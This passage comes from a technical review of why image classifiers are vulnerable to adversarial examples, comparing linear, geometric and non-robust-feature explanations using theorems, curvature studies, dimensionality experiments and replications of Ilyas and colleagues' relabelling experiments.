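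With random weights, most of the score's terms cancel, so the score itself stays about the same size as the image grows. The ratio that Tanay and Griffin expected to stay constant therefore grows with √d.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the gradient scales in this way in ReLU networks of any depth or layout, including convolutional networks, as long as no connections skip layers. The proof assumes that the weights have mean zero and the usual initial variance, are independent between layers, and are uncorrelated within a unit. It also assumes that each ReLU blocks half of its inputs regardless of the weights. Training breaks the assumptions about the weights, so the theorem strictly applies only to untrained networks.

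To test whether the pattern survives training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to as many as 256 by copying pixels, and trained a convolutional network at each size. Accuracy did not depend on image size, but the sum of the absolute gradient entries grew with √d, so the networks trained on larger images were more vulnerable. Strong adversarial training removed this dependence on size.

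This seems to contradict Tanay and Griffin's result, since both experiments enlarged images without adding much information. The results probably differ because the models were trained differently. Training a support vector machine penalises large weights, so if one pixel becomes 49 copies, each copy gets about 1/49 of the original weight, and the sum of the absolute weights hardly changes. A neural network starts with a different random weight on each copy. Nothing in ordinary training evens out these weights, because the copies are always identical in the training images. An attacker, however, can change each copy separately.

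*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) supports this reading. It proves that reducing the variance of the starting weights from 1/d to 1/d² shrinks the gradient in directions where the data never vary. Adversarial perturbations in those directions are then about as long as the image itself. Penalising large weights during training has a similar effect. Both remedies reduce the gradient, and neither relies on making the network less linear.

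The best evidence for the steep-slope claim comes from another experiment by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, who trained CIFAR-10 networks in several ways, some with a direct penalty on the gradient and others on perturbed images. For perturbations of up to 0.5% of the brightness range, just over one brightness step, vulnerability followed the average size of the gradient almost exactly, whichever training method they used. Penalising the gradient also gave the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability as adversarial training. Since the penalty acts directly on the slope, these results are evidence that steeper slopes cause vulnerability.

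### Theorems about random networks

Several theorems suggest that networks have steep slopes even before training. A linear function with random weights is the simplest example. If the weight vector w has length 1, the score w·x of an image x with d dimensions typically has a magnitude of about ‖x‖/√d, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given image. This magnitude is also the distance from x to the boundary where the score changes sign, so the boundary is only a small fraction of ‖x‖ away.

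*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proved a similar result for ReLU networks with random weights in which every layer is much narrower than the one before. For any fixed nonzero input x, following the gradient over a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors, almost always flips the sign of the output. The result holds for any data distribution.

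Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, extended this to two-layer ReLU networks with more units than inputs, as long as the number of units isn't close to exponential in d, and showed that a single gradient step is enough. When the image has length √d, the output and the length of the gradient are both around 1, and the gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d. A step of length about 1 therefore flips the output's sign. For ReLU networks, the proof also works with one fixed direction for all inputs, which gives a universal perturbation.

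*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) showed that random ReLU networks of any fixed depth are vulnerable because they are very close to linear, provided their layer widths are not too different. But if the number of layers grows as a suitable power of d, a random network's output is nearly constant, so there is no nearby decision boundary. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proved a later theorem for general activations, and *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proved one for convolutional networks of fixed depth and any width.

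The predicted distance is of the right order for trained networks. The root-mean-square pixel value, ‖x‖/√d, is around 0.5 for a typical photograph at any resolution. The dense attack in Xu and colleagues' comparison needed perturbations with an average ℓ2 size of 0.35 on CIFAR-10 and 0.68 on ImageNet. Daniely and Schacham scaled each image so that ‖x‖/√d was 1, trained networks to separate odd digits from even ones, and found most perturbations at a distance of a few units. The agreement is only rough, because the theorems leave constants unspecified.

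The theorems also may not carry over to trained networks, because a random network has not learned any correct classifications that a perturbation could change. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) partly addresses this by proving that one gradient step still fools wide networks trained in the "lazy" regime, where the weights stay close to their random starting values. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) does not rely on random weights, and proves that, in some settings, training leads two-layer ReLU networks towards vulnerable solutions even when robust ones exist. Neither result establishes that an ordinary trained image classifier is nearly linear, a question that Bartlett and colleagues left open.

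### Robust networks are more linear

If linearity caused the vulnerability, adversarial training should make networks less linear. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, found the reverse. They measured the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its gradient changes as the image changes, before and after training a CIFAR-10 network further on adversarial examples. The curvature dropped sharply and the decision boundaries became flatter. The network's accuracy under different attacks, at a budget of 4/255, points the same way:

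| Network | Fast gradient sign method | Projected gradient descent, 7 steps | Projected gradient descent, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 38.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial training | 61.0% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

If the scores were linear across the budget, recomputing the gradient would help the attacker very little. This was roughly true of the robust network, but for the standard network the extra steps cut accuracy from 38% almost to zero. Salvatore and colleagues likewise note that the linear account does not easily explain why iterative attacks work so much better than single-step ones.

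Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then penalised curvature directly, without training on adversarial examples. At a budget of 8/255, this raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under attack from 0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. In 2019, Qin and colleagues tested their own version of the method on a larger network with stronger attacks, and it kept 45.5% accuracy. Their alternative, which penalises both γ and the slope, reached 52.8%, compared with 49.8% for adversarial training on the same architecture. The gain from reducing curvature was therefore real, although all these accuracies are well below the current best for CIFAR-10.

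A one-dimensional example shows why curvature matters. Suppose the loss has to rise by 1 before the label changes, and its slope at the image is 1. If the loss is linear, the attacker has to move a distance of 1. If the slope increases at a rate of 4 per unit of distance, a move of 0.5 is enough, the same as for a linear loss with a slope of 2.

These experiments concern the loss, but Goodfellow and colleagues' argument concerns the scores, and even exactly linear scores can produce a very curved loss. For example, if an attack on a two-class linear classifier moves the margin from 5 to −5, the loss rises from 0.007 to 5.007, whereas extrapolating from its slope at the original image gives a rise of only 0.07. The gap between single-step and iterative attacks is therefore better evidence against the linear account than the curvature of the loss.

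Penalising curvature also reduces the slope. If the loss is linear across the budget, any step that raises it has an opposite step that lowers it by the same amount. The loss can't fall below zero, so neither step can change it by more than its starting value. A loss that starts at 0.1 can rise to 0.2 at most, and the label can't change until the loss reaches at least 0.69. A network that is confidently correct and has a linear loss must therefore have a shallow slope. This fits Qin and colleagues' finding that penalising γ alone can be enough, although penalising the slope as well worked better on ImageNet.

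Of the three claims, the one about steep slopes is the best supported. Standard networks are locally linear over about one brightness step (1/255), but a linear approximation describes them poorly at 4/255. Linearity is not the cause of adversarial examples in general, because robust networks are more linear than standard ones. The original argument is still right that many small changes aligned with the gradient add up, and this applies wherever the gradient is large compared with the margin.

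Making networks less linear can give a false impression of robustness. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on single-step adversarial examples, and its error under that attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Bubeck and colleagues recount that later work showed networks trained this way still fail against multi-step attacks. Qin and colleagues found that training against one or two steps produced a very non-linear loss, with γ around 10, while training against four or more steps brought γ down to around 0.1. Adversarial examples still exist in the non-linear networks, but the gradient at the image no longer leads a weak attack to them. Encouraging linearity helps prevent this failure, according to *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022).

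### The perturbations it predicts

If the score is linear with gradient g, the best perturbation under each measure of size follows directly. The last column gives the size needed to shift the score by 0.96 when all 3,072 entries of g are 0.01 in size:

| Measure of size | Predicted perturbation | Size needed |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | Every value changes by the full budget, following the sign of g | 0.031 |
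| ℓ2 | Every value changes in proportion to its entry in g | 1.73 |
| ℓ1 | Only the value with the largest entry changes, then the next once it reaches the end of its range | 96 |
| ℓ0 | The values with the largest entries change, each as far as its range allows | 96 values |
| Sum of ℓ2 sizes over 2 × 2 patches | The patch where g is longest changes, in proportion to g, then the next | 27.7 |

The figure for ℓ0 assumes that each value can move across its whole range, from 0 to 1 or back.

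If the perturbation budget is small enough, this table applies to any classifier with a gradient, regardless of why the gradient is steep. A StrAttack perturbation that falls on the patches with the largest gradients therefore does not support the linear explanation over other explanations.

The linear explanation's predictions can fail at larger perturbation budgets. Under an ℓ∞ budget, a linear loss has a single best perturbation, and projected gradient descent should reach it from any starting point. But when Mądry and colleagues ran it from different starting points, it found perturbations that were far apart.

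Sparse attacks are a particularly poor test because they change a few values by large amounts, and the gradient at the original image is least reliable for large changes. Daniely and Schacham point out that if a linear classifier spreads its weights evenly, an attacker who changes only a few values has to push them far outside their legal range. In the example above, an attacker who stays within the range has to change 96 values. Yet the one-pixel attack, which changes only three values, fooled CIFAR-10 networks on about three in ten images. Those networks must either have been far more sensitive to some pixels than to others or have responded non-linearly to such large changes, and we can't tell which from the perturbation alone.

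## The explanation from data geometry

Linear behaviour can explain how small changes to many pixels add up, but not why the decision boundary is so close to ordinary images. Some geometric explanations for this closeness are based on where the boundary lies relative to the small part of image space that photographs occupy. Others are based on a property of high-dimensional space, where almost every point can be close to any large enough region.

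### Directions in which images hardly vary

A 32 × 32 grid of randomly chosen colours looks like static. In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so natural images lie on or near a set with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixel values. Researchers call this set the data manifold.

Principal component analysis gives a rough idea of how many dimensions the data mostly occupy. It finds perpendicular directions in image space and ranks them by how much the data vary along each. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi report in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* that 98 of the 3,072 directions in CIFAR-10 account for 90% of the variance, and 216 account for 95%.

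Test images also hardly vary along those 2,856 directions, so a classifier's behaviour along them may barely affect its test accuracy. But an attacker can move an image in any direction, including these.

### A tilted boundary

Szegedy and colleagues had guessed that misclassified inputs form tiny pockets scattered through image space, much as rational numbers are scattered among the real numbers. Tanay and Griffin proposed a simpler explanation, that a smooth boundary separates the classes correctly but is tilted so that it almost touches the data.

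Suppose an image has two values, x and y, and the data consist of one class at (1, 0) and another at (−1, 0). Here are two linear classifiers that label each image by the sign of a score:

| Score | Accuracy | Distance from (1, 0) to the boundary | Smallest perturbation that reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 100% | 1 | (−1, 0) |
| x + 10y | 100% | 0.0995 | (−0.0099, −0.099) |

Both classifiers give the data the same scores, 1 and −1, so no test on such data could distinguish them. But the second classifier's boundary is ten times closer, and the shortest way to reach it is to change y, which never varies in the data.

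Tanay and Griffin test for adversarial examples by reflecting an image across the boundary. Reflecting (1, 0) across the first boundary gives (−1, 0), a real member of the other class. Reflecting it across the second gives about (0.98, −0.20), which is close to the original image but scores −1. They measure the strength of the effect by the angle between the classifier's weights and those of a nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each image to the class with the closer average. The angle is 0° for the first classifier and 84° for the second.

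Real images vary at least slightly in most directions, so tilting the boundary changes the labels the classifier gives to some of them, but the fraction can be very small. If x and y are normally distributed and the variance along y is a millionth of the variance along x, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the labels of only 0.2% of the data. The same tilt brings the boundary about six times closer to an image with y = 0.

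The boundary might tilt because a low-variance direction contains real information about the label, so using it improves accuracy. Tanay and Griffin instead attribute the strongest adversarial examples to overfitting. With weak regularisation, a linear support vector machine uses low-variance directions to fit individual training images, whereas strong regularisation brings it close to the nearest-centroid classifier. Their experiments cover only linear classifiers, and Jetley and colleagues' results on deep networks gave little sign that overfitting caused the vulnerable directions.

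### Weights that training never changes

Melamed and colleagues offer an explanation for the tilt that doesn't involve overfitting. Gradient descent changes a first-layer unit's weights by adding or subtracting multiples of the training images. If no training image has a component in some direction, no update does either, and the weights in that direction keep their random starting values. For example, if a pixel is black in every training image, training never adjusts the weights attached to it, but they affect the output if an attacker brightens the pixel.

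Their theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks in which only the first layer learns. The data lie exactly on a flat subspace, so that ℓ of the d directions in image space are missing from them. If k of the m hidden units are active on an image, the part of the gradient that points along the missing directions has, with high probability, a length of at least

√(kℓ / 2md)

With half the units active and 90% of the directions missing, the slope along the missing directions is 0.47. Training practically stops once the outputs are moderately large, because the loss is then almost flat. If the output for an image is 5 and the slope stays at 0.47, a step of about 11 along the missing directions brings the output to zero. An image whose values are around 1 has a length of 55 if it has 3,072 values and 388 if it has 150,528, so the step is smaller relative to the length of larger images.

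A steep slope at one point doesn't guarantee a nearby boundary, so Melamed and colleagues also prove that a suitable perturbation exists. A single direction works for every image on the subspace, so the perturbation is universal except for its sign and size. But the proof requires far more missing directions than hidden units. For images with 3,072 values, it can cover networks with at most eight hidden units. Melamed and colleagues regard this as a limitation of the proof technique.

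They also tested the mechanism on three-layer networks, using MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions. When they shrank the first layer's starting weights, attacks perpendicular to the data's subspace needed larger perturbations, but there was almost no effect on attacks within the subspace. So in these networks, leftover starting weights cause part of the vulnerability.

Leftover starting weights probably matter less in ordinary image classifiers. Engineers usually train these with a penalty on large weights, which shrinks the leftovers at every step. With a step size of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.0005, less than 1% of their starting size would remain after 100,000 steps, yet networks trained with such penalties are still vulnerable. Transfer is also hard to explain this way, because two networks with independent starting weights have independent leftovers, so a perturbation that exploits one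 network's leftovers should hardly affect the other.

### The dimpled manifold model

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) describes how the boundary could end up close to the data everywhere. In the first phase of training, which is usually fast, a randomly oriented boundary moves very close to the image manifold. In the second phase, which is usually slower, the boundary develops shallow bulges that put each training image on the correct side.

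Suppose all photographs lie on a sheet of paper, with cats and dogs a few centimetres apart. A boundary that cut across the paper between them would be centimetres from most photographs. In the dimpled model, the boundary is a second sheet lying almost flat against the first, passing a millimetre below each cat and a millimetre above each dog. An attacker can make the classifier label a cat as a dog by moving the photograph just over a millimetre down, off the paper, without bringing it any closer to a real dog. Shamir and colleagues argue that this explains why the perturbations are small and why they look like noise rather than the target class.

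The two pictures imply different boundary shapes, and Paiton and colleagues measured the shape in 2026. If the boundary between two classes is flat, the shortest route to it follows a single direction, and every direction perpendicular to that one runs parallel to the boundary. A CIFAR-10 image has nine rival classes, so flat boundaries could account for at most nine mutually perpendicular directions that lead to a nearby boundary. Paiton and colleagues found nearby boundary points in more than fifty such directions, so a tilted flat boundary can't fully explain adversarial examples in deep networks.

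They also found that the boundary curves more where it separates a photograph from an adversarial example than where it separates two photographs. That fits a boundary that bends around individual images. But Shamir and colleagues hold that adversarial training mainly deepens the dimples. Deeper dimples of the same width would make the boundary more curved, whereas adversarial training made it flatter. This result is consistent with the model only if the dimples also become much wider.

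### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele reported in 2019 that adversarial examples also exist on the data manifold, where a classifier should be safe if its vulnerability came only from directions that leave the manifold. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that moving off the manifold can't be the full explanation. Melamed and colleagues' experiments support this conclusion, since attacks that stayed within the data's subspace still succeeded and smaller initial weights did not hinder them.

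This test is always approximate on photographs because nobody has an exact description of the manifold. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), better known as *Adversarial Spheres*, avoids this problem by using artificial data. Gilmer and colleagues trained networks on points from two concentric high-dimensional spheres, so the manifold was known exactly. They proved that, for any classifier, the error rate limits how far a typical point can be from the nearest misclassified one. Several trained networks came close to this limit.

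On this dataset, then, the networks were nearly as robust as their error rates allowed. The only way to move errors further from typical points was to make fewer of them, whereas a boundary's tilt could in principle be removed without losing accuracy.

### Concentration of measure

The limit comes from a property of high-dimensional spaces called concentration of measure. On a sphere of radius 1 in three dimensions, 10% of the surface lies within 0.1 of the plane through the equator. In 3,072 dimensions, all but about three parts in 100 million of the surface lies that close. This happens because the squares of a point's coordinates must add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 1/√3,072, or 0.018.

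Almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any given equator. More generally, if a region covers half of the sphere, almost every point outside the region is close to it, because no region of that area leaves more points far away than a half-sphere does.

Smaller regions are also close to almost everything. Suppose a classifier misclassifies a share of the sphere. Its errors are furthest from a typical point if they form a single round cap, and the average distance to that cap is roughly z/√d, where z is the number of standard deviations that cuts off the same share of a normal distribution:

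| Error rate | Average distance, 3,072 dimensions | Average distance, 20 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.030 | 0.37 |
| 1% | 0.042 | 0.52 |
| 1 in a million | 0.086 | 1.1 |

On the unit sphere in 3,072 dimensions, a classifier that misclassifies one point in a million still has an error within about 0.09 of a typical point, while two random points are about 1.4 apart. To double the distance to the nearest error that is typical at a 1% error rate, the error rate would have to fall below two in a million.

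The right-hand column is only a rough approximation, but it shows that the argument depends on the dimension of the data. If images really vary in about 20 ways, concentration on the manifold doesn't force errors to lie near a typical image.

The √d rule for random noise is another consequence of concentration. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart and found a successful attack on about 90% of test images. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of those images. With noise up to twice the length of the adversarial perturbation, at least one random perturbation succeeded on only 0.17% of the images. With noise up to ten times the length, the figure was 41%, compared with 2.5% for an ImageNet ResNet50.

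### Claims that adversarial examples are inevitable

Gilmer and colleagues' limit concerns the distance from an image to an error, so it doesn't apply to a perfect classifier. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), Shafahi, Huang and colleagues removed this restriction by considering the distance to any change of label. They treated images as points in a unit cube with one dimension per pixel value. For any region that fills half of the cube, the share of the cube more than ε away from it is at most e^(−πε²). At ε = 2, that is less than four in a million, whatever the number of dimensions. By comparison, two random points in a 3,072-dimensional cube are typically 22.6 apart.

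Now take a class to which the classifier assigns less than half of the cube. The other labels fill more than half, so nearly every point in the cube is close to one of them. This gives a bound on the share of the class's images that the classifier gets wrong or that have an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of ε. In the corrected form printed by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, the share is at least

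1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

Here U is the highest density the class reaches anywhere in the cube. If the class's images were spread evenly over the cube, U would be 1, and at least 99.3% of them would be vulnerable to perturbations of length 1, whatever the classifier's architecture or training method.

But images aren't spread evenly, and the bound is sensitive to this assumption. At ε = 1 it becomes empty once U exceeds 145. That happens if just eight of the 3,072 values stay within half of their range, because the images then occupy at most 1/256 of the cube. If every value stayed within half of its range, the bound would be empty up to ε = 26, which is more than the typical distance between two random points.

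### Whether real images meet the assumptions

To test the density assumption, Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by copying each pixel into a block, but the results were inconclusive. Other researchers later estimated how strongly MNIST and CIFAR-10 concentrate. Both datasets have small images, so they can't show what happens as the resolution of the same pictures increases.

In 2023, Pal, Sulam and Vidal proved that a robust classifier is possible only if at least one class is localised, meaning that most of its images fit into a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. This condition is not sufficient, because the classes must also be far enough apart.

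Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested for localisation in June 2026 on photographs of vegetable seeds (VegSeed), photographs of food (Food-30), and pictures from ten image generators (ResynthDB). They reduced large originals to several resolutions, so the content stayed the same. For each class they fitted a box around the images, aligned with the principal components, and computed

λ = −ln(volume of the box) / n

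where n is the number of pixel values. A value of 0.80 means that the box's sides have a geometric mean of e^(−0.80), or 0.45. These were the averages over classes:

| Dataset | 32 × 32 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

Because λ stays well above zero, the classes meet the criterion for localisation, and because it rises, the volume may shrink even faster than exponentially. This makes Shafahi and colleagues' bound uninformative in practice. With λ = 0.80, the bound would become informative only for perturbations that typically change each value by half of its range, whereas successful attacks in the same study usually changed values by 1% or less.

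The exact values of λ are less certain. A box needs more images than dimensions to have any volume, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating and otherwise altering the originals. VegSeed has only 300 originals per class, and altered copies of them probably vary less than 30,000 separate photographs would, which makes the box too small and λ too large. Still, λ would have to be hundreds of times smaller for the bound to be useful.

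### Vulnerability at higher resolutions

The failure of the theorem's assumptions doesn't mean that dimension has no effect. The June study also trained 192 networks, covering four architectures, four resolutions, three datasets, and either no defence or one of three defences. For each network it recorded the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool the network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table gives the square root of that figure for the most robust network at the lowest and highest resolutions, and the corresponding ℓ2 length:

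| Dataset | Typical change per value, 64 × 64 | Typical change per value, 400 × 400 | ℓ2 length, 64 × 64 | ℓ2 length, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.026 | 0.0066 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 0.018 | 0.0075 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 0.0084 | 0.0018 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to construct as dimension increases. This is true if the perturbation is measured by the change per value, which affects how visible it is. The perturbation's total length increased, but by much less than the length of the images, which grew about sixfold.

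These results fall between the constant ℓ2 length that concentration of measure would predict and the constant change per value that Tanay and Griffin found in their experiment with enlarged digits. They don't show that geometry is the cause, because the random starting weights that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues studied would also make networks more sensitive at higher resolutions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect comes from high-dimensional geometry, the distribution of real images, or the networks' architecture.

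### The set of inputs a network assigns to a class

Salvatore and colleagues argue that earlier work measured the wrong dimension. They focus on the dimension of the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class, rather than the number of pixels or the dimension of the data. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold. If the "cat" set extends in nearly every direction through image space, then every image of a dog will be close to it.

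To sample the set, they start from an image of uniform random noise and change it by gradient ascent to raise the probability of the class, keeping pixel values in range. They stop once the probability passes 90%. They repeat this from many noise images and measure how the results vary. Their main measure is the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where the λs are now the variances along the principal components. Four equal variances give a ratio of 4, while variances of 3, 1, 0 and 0 give 16/10, or 1.6. A second measure compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, which become more alike as the dimension grows. With a limited number of samples it gives only a lower bound.

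They applied the first measure to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers and to CLIP, a model trained to match images with text:

| Network | Pixel values | Ratio for the network's class | Ratio for natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| Standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
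| CLIP | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

For CLIP, a string of meaningless letters gave about the same ratio as "a photo of a bedroom". Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower ratios, and for these networks the search had to move further from the starting noise to reach the class. Samples from standard networks looked like noise, but in the most robust networks, a few samples from the classes with the lowest ratios were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer.

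Salvatore and colleagues conclude that robustness requires reducing this dimension to something like that of human concepts. The correlation is clear, but several features of the measurement weaken the causal claim. Strictly speaking, the set has all 3,072 dimensions in every CIFAR-10 network, robust or not, because a small enough change in any direction keeps the probability above 90%. The ratio measures how evenly the samples spread across those dimensions.

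That spread depends on where the search begins. The search starts from uniform noise, which already has a ratio of about 3,072, and stops as soon as it succeeds. If a small change is enough to reach the class, the samples stay close to the initial noise, so their ratio is high. A high ratio is therefore partly another measure of how little change is needed.

The 90% threshold also excludes most real images of the class from the set measured for robust networks, which may make that set look narrower. Standard networks often exceed 95% confidence on CIFAR-10 photographs, but robust networks typically reach 60% to 70% on the photographs they classify correctly.

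High dimension isn't sufficient for vulnerability either. In Tanay and Griffin's problem with black or white half-images, the linear classifier gives each class half of a 10,000-dimensional cube but has no adversarial examples. One of Salvatore and colleagues' networks had 43% robust accuracy, but its ratio for "frog" was 3,016, almost as high as in the standard network, which had 0% robust accuracy. An experiment that changed the dimension directly, without adversarial training, would be a better test.

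### The perturbations that geometry predicts

If the decision boundary is close to natural images because it tilts toward the data manifold or follows it closely, perturbations should lie mainly in directions where natural images vary little. In photographs, those are mostly the high spatial frequencies. Maiya and colleagues' results fit this prediction for standard CIFAR-10 networks but not for ImageNet ones. Jetley and colleagues found that networks classify by many of the same directions that make them vulnerable, which is also hard to reconcile with a purely off-manifold explanation.

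Concentration of measure implies that some nearby point has a different label, but not which direction it lies in or what the change looks like. Salvatore and colleagues' account more specifically implies that perturbations towards a class should resemble that class only when the network assigns a narrow set of inputs to it. This fits the fact that perturbations of adversarially trained models are more recognisable, but other explanations of robustness predict the same.

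Sparse perturbations are poorly suited to testing the off-manifold idea. In CIFAR-10, 216 directions contain 95% of the data's variance, while each image has 3,072 values. If an attacker changes one value, on average across all values only 216/3,072, or 7%, of the squared length of the change lies within those directions. The other 93% lies outside them, whatever the network has learned. A one-pixel perturbation will therefore usually appear to leave the manifold simply because it changes only one pixel.

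## The explanation from non-robust features

A decision boundary may tilt towards a direction in which images hardly vary because of an accident of training, or because that direction contains information about the label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued for the second explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. In their account, photographs contain faint patterns that people can't see but that predict the label on new images as well as training images. Training only for accuracy rewards a network for using these patterns just as it does for using visible features such as ears and tails, so an attacker can fool the network by overwriting the patterns.

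### Useful and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues call any function f that turns an image into a number a feature, and scale it to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over the data. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has made the worst change the budget allows:

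E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can push this worst-case average below zero.

For example, suppose we measure pixel values from mid-grey, so that they run from −0.5 to 0.5. One value is always at an end of its range, and its sign matches the label in 90% of images. Each of 2,500 other values equals 0.004y plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Here are two features under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, about two and a half brightness steps:

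| Feature | Accuracy on its own | Average of y·f(x) | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strong value | 90% | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| The sum of the 2,500 faint values | 97.7% | 0.89 | −1.34 |

A single faint value predicts the label correctly only 51.6% of the time, so nobody looking at the image would notice the pattern, but the sum of these values is the better predictor. An attacker can also easily reverse the sum, because only 0.004 of each value depends on the label and the attacker can change each value by 0.01.

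The definition of a non-robust feature is somewhat broader than the idea behind it. If we add a useless but very sensitive term to a robust feature, the sum still correlates with the label, but an attacker can reverse that correlation by changing the useless term, so the sum counts as non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues credit this construction to Gabriel Goh and accept that their definition allows it. They rely on their experiments to show that real networks use more than features of this kind.

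### A training set without non-robust features

Nobody can list the features of a photograph and delete the non-robust ones, so Ilyas and colleagues used a trained network as a filter. Let g(x) be the activations in the network's last hidden layer when it processes a training image x. They started from another training image x₀, chosen without regard to the label of x, and changed it by gradient descent to minimise

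‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂

The resulting image x_r took the label of x. If g comes from an adversarially trained network, x_r should contain whatever that network responds to in x. The rest of x_r comes from x₀ and has no systematic relation to the label. They called the set of these images a robust dataset. As a control, they built a non-robust dataset the same way with a standard network, and its images still looked mostly like x₀.

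They then trained new networks on each dataset in the ordinary way, with no attacks during training. In January 2026, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and measured accuracy under a targeted attack with 100 steps:

| Training | Ordinary images | ε = 3/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
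| Standard, non-robust dataset | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Standard, robust dataset | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |

At the smaller budget, changing only the training images raised robust accuracy from 3.7% to 42.2%. Ilyas and colleagues took a similar result of their own as evidence that the vulnerability comes from the data and not just from the training method. But at 8/255, the benefit almost disappears.

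### Learning from wrong labels

In their other experiment, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class for each training image and added a small perturbation that made a standard network classify the image as that class. They then changed the image's label to the target, so a picture of a dog with a faint perturbation towards "cat" became a training example of a cat. They made one version of the dataset with random targets and another in which the target depended on the true class so that, for instance, every image got the label of the next class in the list.

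A person could not learn the classes from either version. With random targets, a picture of a dog is equally likely to have any of the ten labels. With shifted targets, a person would learn to call every dog by the next class's name and would get every test image wrong. The test images are also ordinary photographs with their correct labels and no perturbations. A new network trained on the altered images nonetheless classified many of them correctly:

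| Labels in training | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, replication | Restricted ImageNet, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no perturbations | 95.3% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 62.0% | 87.9% |
| Shifted targets | 43.7% | 33.4% | 64.4% |

Crawford and colleagues carried out the replication. Guessing would give an accuracy of 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on Restricted ImageNet, which has nine broad classes of photographs. The replicated accuracy for shifted targets is ten percentage points below the original, but still more than three times the rate for guessing.

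### From the experiment to the cause

Getting from these accuracies to an explanation of adversarial examples takes several premises:

1. The visible objects in the relabelled images can't teach a network the correct labels.
2. The network must therefore have learned them from the perturbations.
3. What it learned works on ordinary photographs, so the perturbations contain patterns that also occur there and predict the label.
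4. Standard networks rely on those patterns, which is why small perturbations fool them.

The objection to the opening premise is that robust features may leak into the relabelled images. A perturbation towards "cat" could add a faint but real cat shape, and a network might learn from it over 50,000 images. Goh measured this leakage for random targets and found that it accounts for a small amount of test accuracy, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. Leakage is a much less plausible explanation for the shifted version, where any faint cat shape competes with a clearly visible dog that consistently indicates the wrong answer. The 33.4% accuracy in the shifted version is therefore better evidence for the premise than the 62.0% with random targets.

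Evidence from other architectures suggests that the perturbations encode patterns in photographs rather than peculiarities of the network that produced them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five other architectures on shifted data made with a ResNet-50, and some learned much better from it than others. Normally trained versions of the architectures that reached higher test accuracy were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. We would expect this if perturbations transfer because different networks learn the same faint patterns.

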